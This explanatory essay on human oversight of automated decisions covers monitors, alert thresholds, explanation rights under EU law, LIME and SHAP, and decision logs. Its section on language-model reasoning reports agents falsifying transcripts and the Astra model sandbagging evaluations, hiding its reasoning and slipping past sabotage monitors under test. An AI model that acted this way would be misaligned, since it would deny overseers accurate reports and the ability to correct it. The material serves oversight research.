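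The usual safeguard is to make the monitor independent. Buying it from another provider helps only if that provider trained it on different data, and giving it different evidence often matters more. Zhu and Cai argue that people should verify an agent's success against evidence from outside the model's own account, and they warn that groups of agents can fail together. If the purchasing agents record a wrong price and pay it, a monitor that reads only their log will see that the payment matches the price, so it also needs the supplier's original message. Independent evidence also helps protect against false records. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

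A second model needs checking too. People can test it with planted errors, just as they can test human reviewers, which avoids an endless chain of models checking other models. Suppose the bank plants 300 harmful decisions among the day's millions and the monitor flags 270. Its detection rate is then probably between 86% and 93% for errors of that kind, and a person can confirm this by reading 300 files. OpenAI is following the same principle by adding automatic probes that regularly test whether its controls work.

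Planting faults also takes much less reviewer time than waiting for real ones. In the bank example, about one in 99,000 decisions that the monitor does not flag is harmful. Fifty reviewers who did nothing but read those files would find a harmful one about every 17 days.

Independence and planted faults mostly answer the two objections, but people can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, and random sampling is slow to find other kinds if they are rare. A rare, unforeseen error that no monitor detects could therefore continue for months. A human reader might have missed it too, but software would repeat it faster than any person could.

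People are left with authority over the thresholds, which are more than a technical setting. Suppose the bank can bring its alerts down to the 6,000 that fifty reviewers can handle only by raising the threshold until the monitor catches 60% of harmful decisions instead of 90% (another invented figure). The monitor then misses 691 harmful decisions a day instead of 173. Somebody has decided that saving the bank 1,400 salaries is worth 518 more harmful decisions a day. It is reasonable to call this human oversight if that person knows both figures, can change the threshold and must justify the choice to someone outside the lending business. But if an engineer picked the threshold because the queue was too long, it is hard to say who is overseeing the system.

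## What counts as an explanation of a machine decision

The manager who sets the bank's alert threshold needs to know how many harmful decisions the monitor misses. An applicant whom the bank has refused has no use for that figure. She wants to know why it refused her and whether she can do anything about it. Both would call what they need an explanation, so a duty to make AI "explainable" means little until someone answers four questions:

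- What does the explanation cover: the model as a whole, one decision, or a pattern across many decisions?
- Who receives it: an operator, a person affected by the decision, or an auditor?
- When do they get it: before, during or after the decision?
- What should it enable them to do: intervene, contest the decision, or repair the system?

A decision is explainable to someone for a particular purpose if they can get an accurate account of it in a form they can use for that purpose, and in time to use it. The same decision can therefore be explainable to an auditor but not to an operator.

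### What each audience can use

A driver cannot use an explanation while the emergency brake is acting. In the earlier example, only 0.46 seconds remained before the brakes had to come on, too little time to read a warning and act on it. The driver could use an explanation beforehand, such as a note in the manual that the brake works less well in fog. The table shows what people could use during and after a decision in the three cases.

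| | During the decision | Afterwards: the person affected | Afterwards: the investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency brake | Nothing | A driver whose car braked for a shadow can learn that this was the cause, and have the sensor checked | What the sensors measured, what the software took the object to be, when it braked, and which version was running |
| Instant credit | For the few files the bank holds back, a clerk can use the main reasons and the distance from the pass mark | The reasons for the refusal, and what would have changed it | Refusal rates for different groups, and the data and model version behind each score |
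| Purchasing agents | For a held payment, a manager can compare the order with the supplier's message | A supplier can learn which rule delayed its payment | The chain of messages and actions from the misread price to the payment |

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, recommends in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that systems give operators a confidence score and a clear rationale for each decision. This is sensible advice for the clerk and the manager, who have time to read them, but it doesn't help the driver, who doesn't.

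### Transparency, interpretability, traceability and justification

People often use several related words in place of "explainability". Transparency means that people can get information about a system, such as who built it and what it is for. A bank that says on its website that it uses AI is transparent about that, but it hasn't explained why it refused any particular applicant. A model is interpretable if a person can follow how it gets from inputs to output by reading the model itself. A system is traceable if people can reconstruct from logs how it was functioning. The purchasing agents' log might make a payment fully traceable even though nobody has yet worked out why it happened.

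An explanation describes how a decision came about, whereas a justification gives reasons why it is acceptable. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), a paper on what records of decisions should contain, takes this distinction from earlier work on contesting algorithms. A bank could explain perfectly that its model refused an applicant because of her postcode, but the refusal would still be unjustified.

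As Brandes recounts, US courts judge a government agency's action on the grounds the agency invoked when it acted. The agency may later elaborate on those grounds, but it may not add new ones. The same rule would suit machine decisions. An explanation computed a week later can be good if it reports what determined the output at the time, but not if it replaces that with a better-sounding reason.

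### Four forms of explanation

Suppose the bank used a simple scorecard (all the figures are invented). An applicant gets

- 1 point for every €100 of monthly income, up to 40 points
- 1 point for every year at the same address, up to 5 points
- minus 1 point for every €1,000 of debt
- minus 10 points for a missed payment in the past year.

The bank lends to anyone with at least 10 points. One applicant earns €2,800 a month, has lived at her address for three years, owes €26,000 and has missed a payment. Her score is 28 + 3 − 26 − 10 = −5, so the bank refuses her.

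The simplest explanation is the scorecard itself. It is a model that people can read, and the applicant can check the sum by hand.

A feature attribution divides the result among the inputs, usually by comparison with a reference case. The reference might be someone who earns €3,000, has lived at the same address for five years, owes €10,000 and has missed no payments. That person scores 25, which is 30 points more than the applicant. Her debt accounts for 16 of those points, the missed payment for 10, and her income and address for 2 each. The attribution depends heavily on the choice of reference, and her debt would count in her favour if the reference person owed €30,000.

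A counterfactual describes a change that would have reversed the decision: "If you had owed €11,000 or less, we would have accepted you." For an applicant who wants to try again, this is more useful than the attribution. She might conclude from the attribution that the bank refused her because of the missed payment, but without it she would have scored 5, and the bank would still have refused her. A decision usually has more than one counterfactual. She would also have passed with no missed payment and debts of €21,000, so the bank has to choose which changes to mention.

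A formal explanation lists inputs that guarantee the result, whatever the other inputs are. Here, her debt and the missed payment are enough, because even with the maximum points for income and address she would have scored 40 + 5 − 26 − 10 = 9, one point short. This shows that a pay rise alone would not have helped, which she could not have learned from the attribution or the counterfactual.

The bank can publish this scorecard's rules before anyone applies and compute the other three explanations while making each decision, because they take only a little arithmetic. All three take much more computation for a large neural network. Attribution methods often run the model many times on altered inputs, finding a counterfactual requires a search, and a formal explanation needs a proof that covers every possible value of the remaining inputs. Such a proof can take far too long for a large model.

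If an attribution took 1,000 extra runs of the model, the bank would need 200,000 extra runs a second to explain every decision immediately. But an applicant who wants to contest a refusal can wait for an explanation. The bank refuses 30% of applicants, or about 5.2 million a day. If 1% of those refused ask for an explanation, the bank needs only about 600 extra runs a second on average. To produce these explanations later, it must have stored each applicant's data and the exact version of the model used in the decision.

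Engineers set the emergency brake's rule in advance, which is to brake for any obstacle within 63.75 metres, so explaining why the car braked when it did takes no computation. But an investigator may need one of the slower methods to explain why an image-recognition model mistook a shadow for an obstacle.

### Rudin's case for models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that in many cases a bank has no good reason to use a model that is harder to explain than a scorecard.

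Cynthia Rudin argues that a separate explanation of a black box (a model too complicated for people to follow) can't be entirely faithful. If it matched the model in every case, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and readers can't easily tell which cases those are. An interpretable model avoids this problem because people can read what it computes.

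The argument also depends on accuracy, since few people would want a readable model that made far more mistakes. Rudin holds that with well-structured data and meaningful inputs, simple models often perform about as well as complex ones. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that some US courts use to predict reoffending. On data from Florida, a few rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS did. She proposed that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well.

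A scorecard is sometimes less accurate than the model it would replace, and even a small difference matters when a bank makes millions of decisions a day. If switching to a scorecard meant one more wrong decision in every thousand, the bank would make 17,280 more mistakes a day. The people affected might well prefer an accurate model to a readable one. This doesn't refute Rudin's proposal, which applies only where performance is equal, but how much the proposal matters depends on how often it is.

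For data in rows and columns, such as loan applications, there is fairly good evidence that readable models need not be less accurate than black boxes. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues) compared seven kinds of readable model with seven common machine-learning methods on twenty datasets and found no strict trade-off. But black boxes are improving. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann and colleagues, 2025) reported that a pre-trained neural network outperformed earlier leading methods on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. A bank with millions of past loans can't assume that either result holds for its own data, but it can build both kinds of model and compare their accuracy.

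Rudin's proposal helps much less with images and language. No readable model comes close to a modern language model at handling a supplier's emails, so the purchasing company can't replace its agents with a scorecard. It can still make the limits on those agents readable, such as the €10,000 cap on each payment. Similarly, the carmaker's braking rule is readable but depends on an unreadable image model.

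### What the EU's highest court requires

EU law doesn't specify which form of explanation a bank must use, but the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled some explanations out in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The firm told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The refusal was hard to reconcile with the information CK received, including a score, which according to the Austrian court that referred the case showed that her credit standing was very good.

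The Austrian court's appointed expert wanted the firm to disclose, among other things, the mathematical formula and the value it had assigned to CK for each factor. The Court of Justice instead held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. CK must be able to understand which of her data the firm used, and the firm can't refuse to explain the system because it is complex.

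The Court added that the Austrian court could find it transparent enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual. But if the bank mentioned only debt in its letter, its applicant would not know that her address also counted, so the bank would be wise to list the data it used as well. The words "actually applied" also matter because they seem to exclude an explanation that is easy to understand but describes some other calculation.

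A firm that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must still give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. The Court held that EU law does not allow an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret.

The Court tied this right to its purpose of letting people express their point of view and contest the decision. In terms of the four questions, CK is owed an explanation of one decision, after it is made, so that she can challenge it. The judgment concerns decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, so it may not help someone whose refusal a clerk genuinely considered.

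### Article 86 of the AI Act

Under *Article 86* of the AI Act, as published on the EU's official AI Act Service Desk site, a person affected by certain decisions can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The deployer must have based the decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right can apply even when a human takes part in the decision.

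The annex lists credit scoring at point 5(b), as Nannini and colleagues note. Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, points out that the annex excepts systems for detecting financial fraud. A shopper therefore probably can't rely on Article 86 when a fraud model blocks their card. Article 86 also excludes the systems under point 2 of the annex, which covers critical infrastructure. The annex does not list emergency brakes or the purchase of office supplies.

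EU or national law may also restrict the right, which applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and public values, concludes that Article 86 matters only for people who have no right to an explanation under the GDPR. If so, an applicant refused by the bank's software alone would use the GDPR, while an applicant refused by a clerk who used a score would use Article 86.

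It is doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Most of the Act, including Article 86, has applied since 2 August 2026 under the amended Article 113. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027. Until then, a bank could argue that its model is not legally a high-risk system.

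### Twenty-one million explanations a day

Online platforms already have to explain decisions in the large volumes that automated systems produce. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post or restricts an account must send the user a "statement of reasons". The statement must describe the restriction, the facts relied on, any use of automation, which rule the content broke and why it broke that rule, and how the user can seek redress. Platforms also send a copy without personal data to a public database.

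The European Commission, which runs the database, counted 3,804,771,378 statements from 367 platforms in the six months to early September 2026. That is about 21 million a day, or 245 a second, slightly more than the invented bank's 200. Platforms marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated. That share understates the role of software, because a post that software found and a moderator removed would not count as fully automated. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) lists automated detection as a separate field in the database.

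Platforms can evidently produce explanations at this speed, but most contain little information. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) reviews earlier studies of the database. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) estimated that over 99.8% of statements cite a breach of the platform's own terms, not of any law, and found that the free text is often formulaic and machine-generated. Groesch and colleagues found that nearly half of the platforms they analysed gave no meaningful information beyond a mandatory category.

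The categories are part of the problem. Platforms must choose one of seventeen, including "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". Ranucci and colleagues point out that anything a platform's terms prohibit is also a violation of those terms, so a platform can accurately choose this catch-all even when a specific category also applies. The catch-all is first on the Commission's list of the most reported violations. Ranucci and colleagues also used a language model to match platforms' terms to the categories, but it agreed poorly with a human annotator, and they rightly base their argument on the published categories.

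Brandes examined one real statement from each of 25 platforms. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule, and on a stricter reading the number was 24. The sample is tiny, and a language model did the coding, which Brandes then checked. He also found that the database format has no place to say how to challenge a decision. Users may still receive this information, since the law requires it in the notice sent to them, which may contain more than the public copy.

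The bank would make the same mistake if it sent all 5.2 million people it refuses in a day a letter saying "your application did not meet our lending criteria." The letter would be true of every applicant but would help none of them contest the decision. The number of refusals is a poor excuse for sending it, because the bank's software could calculate how much less debt each applicant would have needed to be approved. A platform has a harder job because it has to explain why a particular joke counts as harassment, and there may be no figure, like the amount of debt, that would have changed the decision.

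The database is more useful for studying patterns. For example, Ranucci and colleagues cite a finding that TikTok takes nearly 350 times as many moderation actions per user as X, without a corresponding difference in the depth of the reasons it gives. A regulator could reasonably ask both companies why. But the database leaves out the posts themselves, so nobody can use it to check whether a platform's stated reason for removing a post was the real one.

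## The limits of explanations produced after the decision

The bank can explain a scorecard by showing the applicant how the points add up. It can't do that with a large neural network, so it would have to use a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has made its decision. Many of these methods don't examine the model's internal workings and only record how its output changes when they alter the case. The explanation is only as good as its faithfulness, the degree to which it reports what determined the output. If an applicant spends a year paying off debt because of an unfaithful explanation, the bank may still refuse her.

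### LIME: a simple formula for one decision

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME. A model may be too complicated to describe as a whole but still behave simply for cases that closely resemble a given one. LIME tries to describe only that neighbourhood, in five steps:

1. Divide the case into parts that a person can understand, such as the words of an email or the patches of an image.
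2. Make many copies of the case with random parts removed.
3. Run the model on each copy and record the output.
4. Weight the copies so that those closest to the original count most.
5. Fit a simple formula that adds up the effects of a few parts and comes as close as possible to the model's outputs on the weighted copies.

The numbers in the formula are the explanation. If a filter blocked an email, for example, the formula might give large numbers to "prize" and "winner" and small numbers to the other words.

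With 5,000 copies, a laptop took under three seconds to explain a decision by a model made of 1,000 decision trees. A decision by an image-recognition network took about ten minutes. (Both times are from 2016, and newer hardware would be faster.)

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model behaves in a complicated way even near the case, there may be no simple formula that describes it faithfully. But users can measure how well the formula fits the copies, and a bank that quotes LIME in its letters should know that figure.

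### SHAP: dividing the credit among the inputs

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took a different approach, using a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In their method, SHAP, the players are the model's inputs, or features. The winnings are the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output for a reference group, known as the baseline. Each feature gets its Shapley value, named after Lloyd Shapley, who published the rule in 1953:

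φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set *S* of features that excludes feature *i*. The term v(S) is the model's average output when the features in *S* have the applicant's values and the others have values from the reference group. The second bracket is the change in output when feature *i* joins the set. The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. In other words, SHAP adds the features one at a time, measures how much each changes the output, and averages each feature's change over every order.

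Suppose the bank's model produces a refusal score, and the bank refuses anyone who scores 0.5 or more (all the figures are invented). Someone with ordinary income and ordinary debt scores 0.2. Low income alone raises the score to 0.3, and high debt alone raises it to 0.4. Someone with both low income and high debt scores 0.9.

If we add income first, it raises the score by 0.1, from 0.2 to 0.3, and debt then raises it by 0.6. If we add debt first, it raises the score by 0.2, and income then raises it by 0.5. The averages are:

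- income: (0.1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.3
- debt: (0.6 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.4.

These add up correctly (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.9), but an applicant who subtracts them from her score will draw the wrong conclusion. She would score 0.4 with an ordinary income and 0.3 with ordinary debt, and the bank would accept her either way. Subtracting 0.3 for income gives 0.6, and subtracting 0.4 for debt gives 0.5, so she would think the bank would still refuse her if she fixed only one of the two. The combination of low income and high debt accounts for 0.4 of her score, and SHAP splits that equally between them.

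Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of one number per feature, only Shapley values meet three requirements. The numbers must add up to the output, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's number must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. These rules are sensible for sharing credit, but they don't guarantee that subtracting a feature's number from the score gives the score the applicant would have had without that feature.

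### What the calculation costs

The example needed four scores because two features, each present or absent, make four combinations. With *n* features there are 2ⁿ combinations, which is 1,024 for ten features, about a million for twenty and about a billion for thirty.

Some models avoid this problem. In the earlier scorecard, €1,000 of debt lowered the score by one point whatever the applicant earned, so the order made no difference and each attribution took one subtraction. But *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov et al., 2020) showed that exact values can be infeasible to compute even for logistic regression, which is essentially a scorecard with a curve that turns points into a probability.

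Estimating explanations also takes time. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 credit decisions, or 9.6 seconds each. At that rate, the invented bank would need 576 such processors to explain its 60 refusals a second as fast as it makes them.

Models made of decision trees take much less computation to explain. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) introduced a method that follows the branches of each tree instead of trying every combination of features. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) made this faster still. On an ordinary processor, its program explained 1,000 decisions in 0.002 to 7.7 seconds, depending on the model. Even at the slowest speed, one machine could explain about 130 decisions a second, more than twice what the bank needs.

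This version of SHAP is fast, but it fills in missing features from statistics stored in the tree. Wettenstein and colleagues acknowledge that it can therefore give different explanations for two trees that always produce the same outputs.

### A fast explanation still needs a reader

A post-hoc explanation of an emergency braking decision comes too late for anyone to stop the braking. The bank could explain each refusal before sending the letter, but an explanation prevents harm only if someone acts on it. Even if a clerk needed only ten seconds to read each explanation and judge whether it made sense, the bank would need 2,400 clerks reading for six hours a day to check its 5.2 million daily refusals, however fast its software was.

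### Different methods, different reasons

Two explanations of the same decision can also disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work, and 21 of them had run into such disagreements. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

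The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on four datasets. The methods' explanations differed more for German loan applications than for COMPAS, the score for predicting reoffending, possibly because the loan data had more features. They differed greatly for news articles, where most pairs of methods ranked fewer than a tenth of the most important words in the same position. But LIME and SHAP gave closely matching explanations for photographs when both divided the pictures into the same patches.

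The invented refusal score helps to show why methods disagree. Suppose LIME gives almost no weight to the copy in which both income and debt are ordinary, because it is furthest from the applicant. The formula then has to fit only the other three scores (0.3, 0.4 and 0.9), and it assigns 0.5 to income and 0.6 to debt. Subtracting either number from 0.9 correctly predicts the applicant's score if she changed only that factor. SHAP's 0.3 and 0.4 are also correct, but they measure each factor's share of the whole difference between her score and an ordinary applicant's. The bank would have to make clear in its letter which of these it was reporting.

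Practitioners seem to have no settled way to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists pairs of explanations that disagreed and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule of thumb, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

The same method can also give conflicting explanations of one decision. SHAP software, for example, estimates its values from a random sample of reference cases. Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP twice on one German loan refusal without changing the model or the application. In one run, the top three factors were the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In the other, they were savings, the state of the applicant's current account and credit history. The model was highly confident about this refusal, so it was not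 a borderline case.

How often the most important factor changed between runs varied a lot between datasets. With one neural network and a large credit dataset, the top factor differed in 42.9% of comparisons between runs. With the same kind of network and a smaller German credit dataset, the usual top factor came first about 96% of the time. The importance scores changed little between runs, but when several factors are almost equally important, a small change can reorder them. This is a problem for a bank whose letters list "the main reasons for our decision", as many people would expect them to.

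The bank could get repeatable results by reusing the same random sample, but this would only hide the problem, since another sample might give a different list. Hwang and colleagues recommend running the method several times and reporting how much the results vary. If two factors keep swapping places in the list, the bank could truthfully tell the applicant that they mattered about equally.

### Compared with whom?

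Even exact Shapley values depend on the baseline, as the scorecard's attributions did. The values of 0.3 and 0.4 came from comparing the applicant with someone who had ordinary income and debt. The table shows the values for the same model and applicant with two other baselines.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Credit to income | Credit to debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary income, ordinary debt | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
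| Ordinary income, high debt | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Low income, ordinary debt | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |

When the method compares her with other people in debt, it gives her debt no weight, because a feature can't explain a difference between two people who share it. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that the criteria for choosing a baseline can be unclear.

*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) sensibly proposes choosing the reference group that fits the question. A refused applicant usually wants to know how she differs from people the bank accepted, so accepted applicants are a better baseline for her than all past applicants. The bank should name the reference group in its letter, because the attributions mean little without it. A firm that wants to hide something can also produce attributions that mislead an auditor.

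### When an attribution is no better than a guess

An applicant might reasonably assume that if income has a positive attribution in her refusal score, then raising the feature would raise the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that inferences of this kind can be no more reliable than guessing. Their theorem applies under these conditions:

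- The attributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline average. Also, if the model simply adds up a separate effect for each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own effect. SHAP meets both requirements, as does another common method, Integrated Gradients.
- The feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and the baseline includes some values beyond the range that the question is about.
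- The model could be any member of a family rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the applicant with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify, but linear models don't.
- The user relies on the attribution alone.

Suppose the user wants to know whether the score rises or falls as income increases. Call the rate at which she correctly recognises a rising score her sensitivity, and the rate at which she correctly recognises a falling one her specificity. The theorem states that

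sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin without looking at the model already gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The proof constructs two models that do opposite things near the applicant, then adjusts their behaviour further away until both give her the same attribution. No rule for reading the attribution can then distinguish the two models.

These rates apply to the models in the family on which the user does worst, so the theorem does not rule out SHAP working well on most of the models that banks train. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and used explanation methods to judge which way to change a feature and whether the model was sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing. On simple tabular data, LIME and other methods that use only inputs close to the case could do better, but on images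 every method was about as good as guessing.

The researchers recommend deciding exactly what you want to know and then testing it more directly by running the model on altered inputs. They established the correct answers in their own experiments by running the model on 20 altered copies of each example. The bank could do the same by raising the applicant's income in 20 steps and recording her score at each. This would take far fewer runs than the 1,000 assumed earlier for an attribution, but it would answer only one question. The bank would also have to avoid altered copies that describe impossible people, such as an applicant whose income doubles while her tax bill stays the same.

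### The reasoning that language models write

The purchasing agents may still need these methods, even though a language model can write out its reasoning in text that anyone can read before the payment goes out. This text, known as a chain of thought, is itself an output of the model, and the model may use information that it leaves out.

To test whether an agent's stated reasoning omits something that changed its decision, researchers can add a cue to the request. Suppose a company asks an agent to choose between two suppliers, then repeats the request with a note that the manager likes supplier B. If the agent switches from A to B and its reasoning mentions only price and delivery times, the reasoning is unfaithful. Repeating the test with many cues shows how often such omissions occur. The test can't show that the reasoning is complete, because reasoning that mentions the cue may still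 omit other influences.

In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called chains of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents, according to Gizmodo. The newest measurements support calling them fragile. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability here means how far the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour, according to OpenAI's system card (the technical report published with the model), as quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*. It is narrower than faithfulness, because it covers only what someone would need to catch misconduct.

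The system card describes the fall in Astra's monitorability as "substantial", and The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that it was lower at most output lengths. Astra is also better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, scoring 60.9% to Sol's 16.1%, according to Forkast. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

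OpenAI stresses that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade. It found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and concludes that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The company also considers Astra better behaved overall. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. This is reassuring only if the flags were equally likely to catch misbehaviour in both models. If the flags depended on written reasoning, some of the improvement could be because Astra's reasoning reveals less.

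The design of future models may make the problem worse. Astra uses "looped" processing, passing its internal numbers through the same layers several times before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps.

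Written reasoning is still worth reading for the purchasing company. If an agent writes that it plans to split a payment to stay under the limit, a monitor should raise an alert. But the absence of such a sentence is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, and that evidence has become weaker with OpenAI's newest model.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also study the numbers inside a neural network, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. Its uses by late 2026 depend on how much delay people can accept. A small classifier, or "probe", can read these numbers while the model runs and estimate whether they indicate a particular property, such as an intention to deceive. This takes little extra computation, so a probe can raise an alarm before an agent acts. But it can detect only the property its developers trained it on, and like any other monitor, it can miss cases and raise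 false alarms.

To find out which internal steps led to a particular output, researchers must change some of the numbers, rerun the model and interpret what happens. That suits an investigation after an incident better than live oversight. Neither technique yet gives the company a full account of why its agents made a payment. OpenAI similarly said its results for Astra underscored the importance of developing ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought.

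### Do explanations help people catch errors?

A faithful explanation might still not help the person who reads it. The evidence is mixed, and the results seem to depend on the task.

In Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments, people without expertise in machine learning used LIME to pick which of two models would work better in the real world. They also improved a poor text classifier after seeing which words it relied on. But Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in an experiment cited by Krishna and colleagues, found that supposedly interpretable models can make people less able to detect and correct a model's mistakes. These results are compatible because Ribeiro's participants were looking for a general flaw in a model, while someone checking a single output has to notice that this particular output is wrong, and a plausible list of reasons may make it look right.

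Ribeiro and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanations made people more willing to accept film recommendations and the output of other automated systems. They hold that users will not act on a prediction unless they trust it. More trust improves oversight only if people place it in the right outputs, and overall accuracy can hide whether they do.

Suppose a bank's clerks review 100 refusals by an AI system, 90 of them right and 10 wrong (the figures are invented). Without explanations, the clerks uphold 80 of the right refusals and overturn 6 of the wrong ones, so they handle 86 files correctly. With explanations, they uphold 88 of the right refusals but overturn only 3 of the wrong ones, so they handle 91 correctly. The bank could report that explanations had made its clerks more accurate, even though they caught half as many errors. An experiment on oversight should therefore show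 explanations to only some reviewers, and report separately how many planted errors each group catches and how many correct decisions it overturns.

### What post-hoc explanations are good for

Despite these problems, post-hoc explanations can still be very useful to someone who treats them as leads to follow up. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) likewise presents them as signals to use alongside other ways of debugging and checking a model.

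Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it got 94% of its test messages right. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset, which its high score did not reveal. The explanation didn't have to be exactly right to be valuable, because anyone could confirm the problem by counting words.

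The bank could look for faults in the same way, such as the unforeseen one that made its model refuse people who had recently moved house. If the model is made of decision trees, the bank can compute attributions for every refusal in a day and look for features that rank unexpectedly high. Random variation between runs matters less here because it tends to average out over thousands of cases, but the error from a badly chosen baseline would not, so the bank still needs a direct test. It could take new applications from people who had just moved, change only the date of the move and run the model again. If many refusals became acceptances, the bank would have found the fault.

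How far people should rely on an explanation depends on what they want to do with it, and each use needs its own test.

| Use of the explanation | Test it must pass |
|---|---|
| Stopping a harmful decision | Within the reaction window, people who see the explanation catch more planted errors than people who don't, without overturning many more correct decisions |
| Telling an applicant what to change | The bank reruns the model with that change, and the refusal becomes an acceptance |
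| Telling an applicant what counted most | Changing the named factors affects the score more than changing others, and repeated runs name the same factors |
| Finding a fault across many decisions | The suspected pattern appears in new cases when someone changes only the suspected input |
| Monitoring an agent's written reasoning | When a planted cue changes what the agent does, the text usually mentions the cue |

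A carmaker could use explanations to find faults in an automatic emergency braking system. If attributions for thousands of false alarms pointed to shadows on the road, engineers could edit the shadows out of the recorded images, run the software again and see whether it still triggered the brakes.

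## Logs from which a decision can be reconstructed

The carmaker can run that test only if it still has the images from the moment the brakes came on and the software that interpreted them. With both, it can replay the decision by running the same system on the same inputs and checking that the output matches. It can then change one input at a time to see what difference each change makes. A replay avoids the main weakness of LIME and SHAP because it tests the original model instead of a simplified description of it. But someone must have arranged to keep the necessary records before anything went wrong.

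### What to keep

The table lists what a complete record contains, and a question that nobody can answer if an item is missing.

| Item | Question that nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|
| Input | Did the applicant really owe €26,000, or did someone mistype her debt? |
| Version of the model and its settings | Would the model that refused her in March have accepted her after the April update? |
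| Random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) | Did the replay come out differently because of the investigator's change, or by chance? |
| Retrieved data | What price did the supplier's website show when the agent read it? |
| Tool calls and their results | Did the agent request the wrong payment, or did the payment software get a correct request wrong? |
| Output | Does the replay match the original decision? |
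| Results of run-time checks | Did the check approve the payment, or did it never run? |
| Human actions | Did a clerk confirm the refusal, and after how long? |
| Synchronised time | Did the manager's stop command come before the payment or after it? |

Clocks matter more in fast systems, which is why financial regulators set accuracy rules for traders' clocks. If the clocks on two of the purchasing company's computers differ by two seconds, nobody can be sure of the order of the 40 log entries the agents write in that time.

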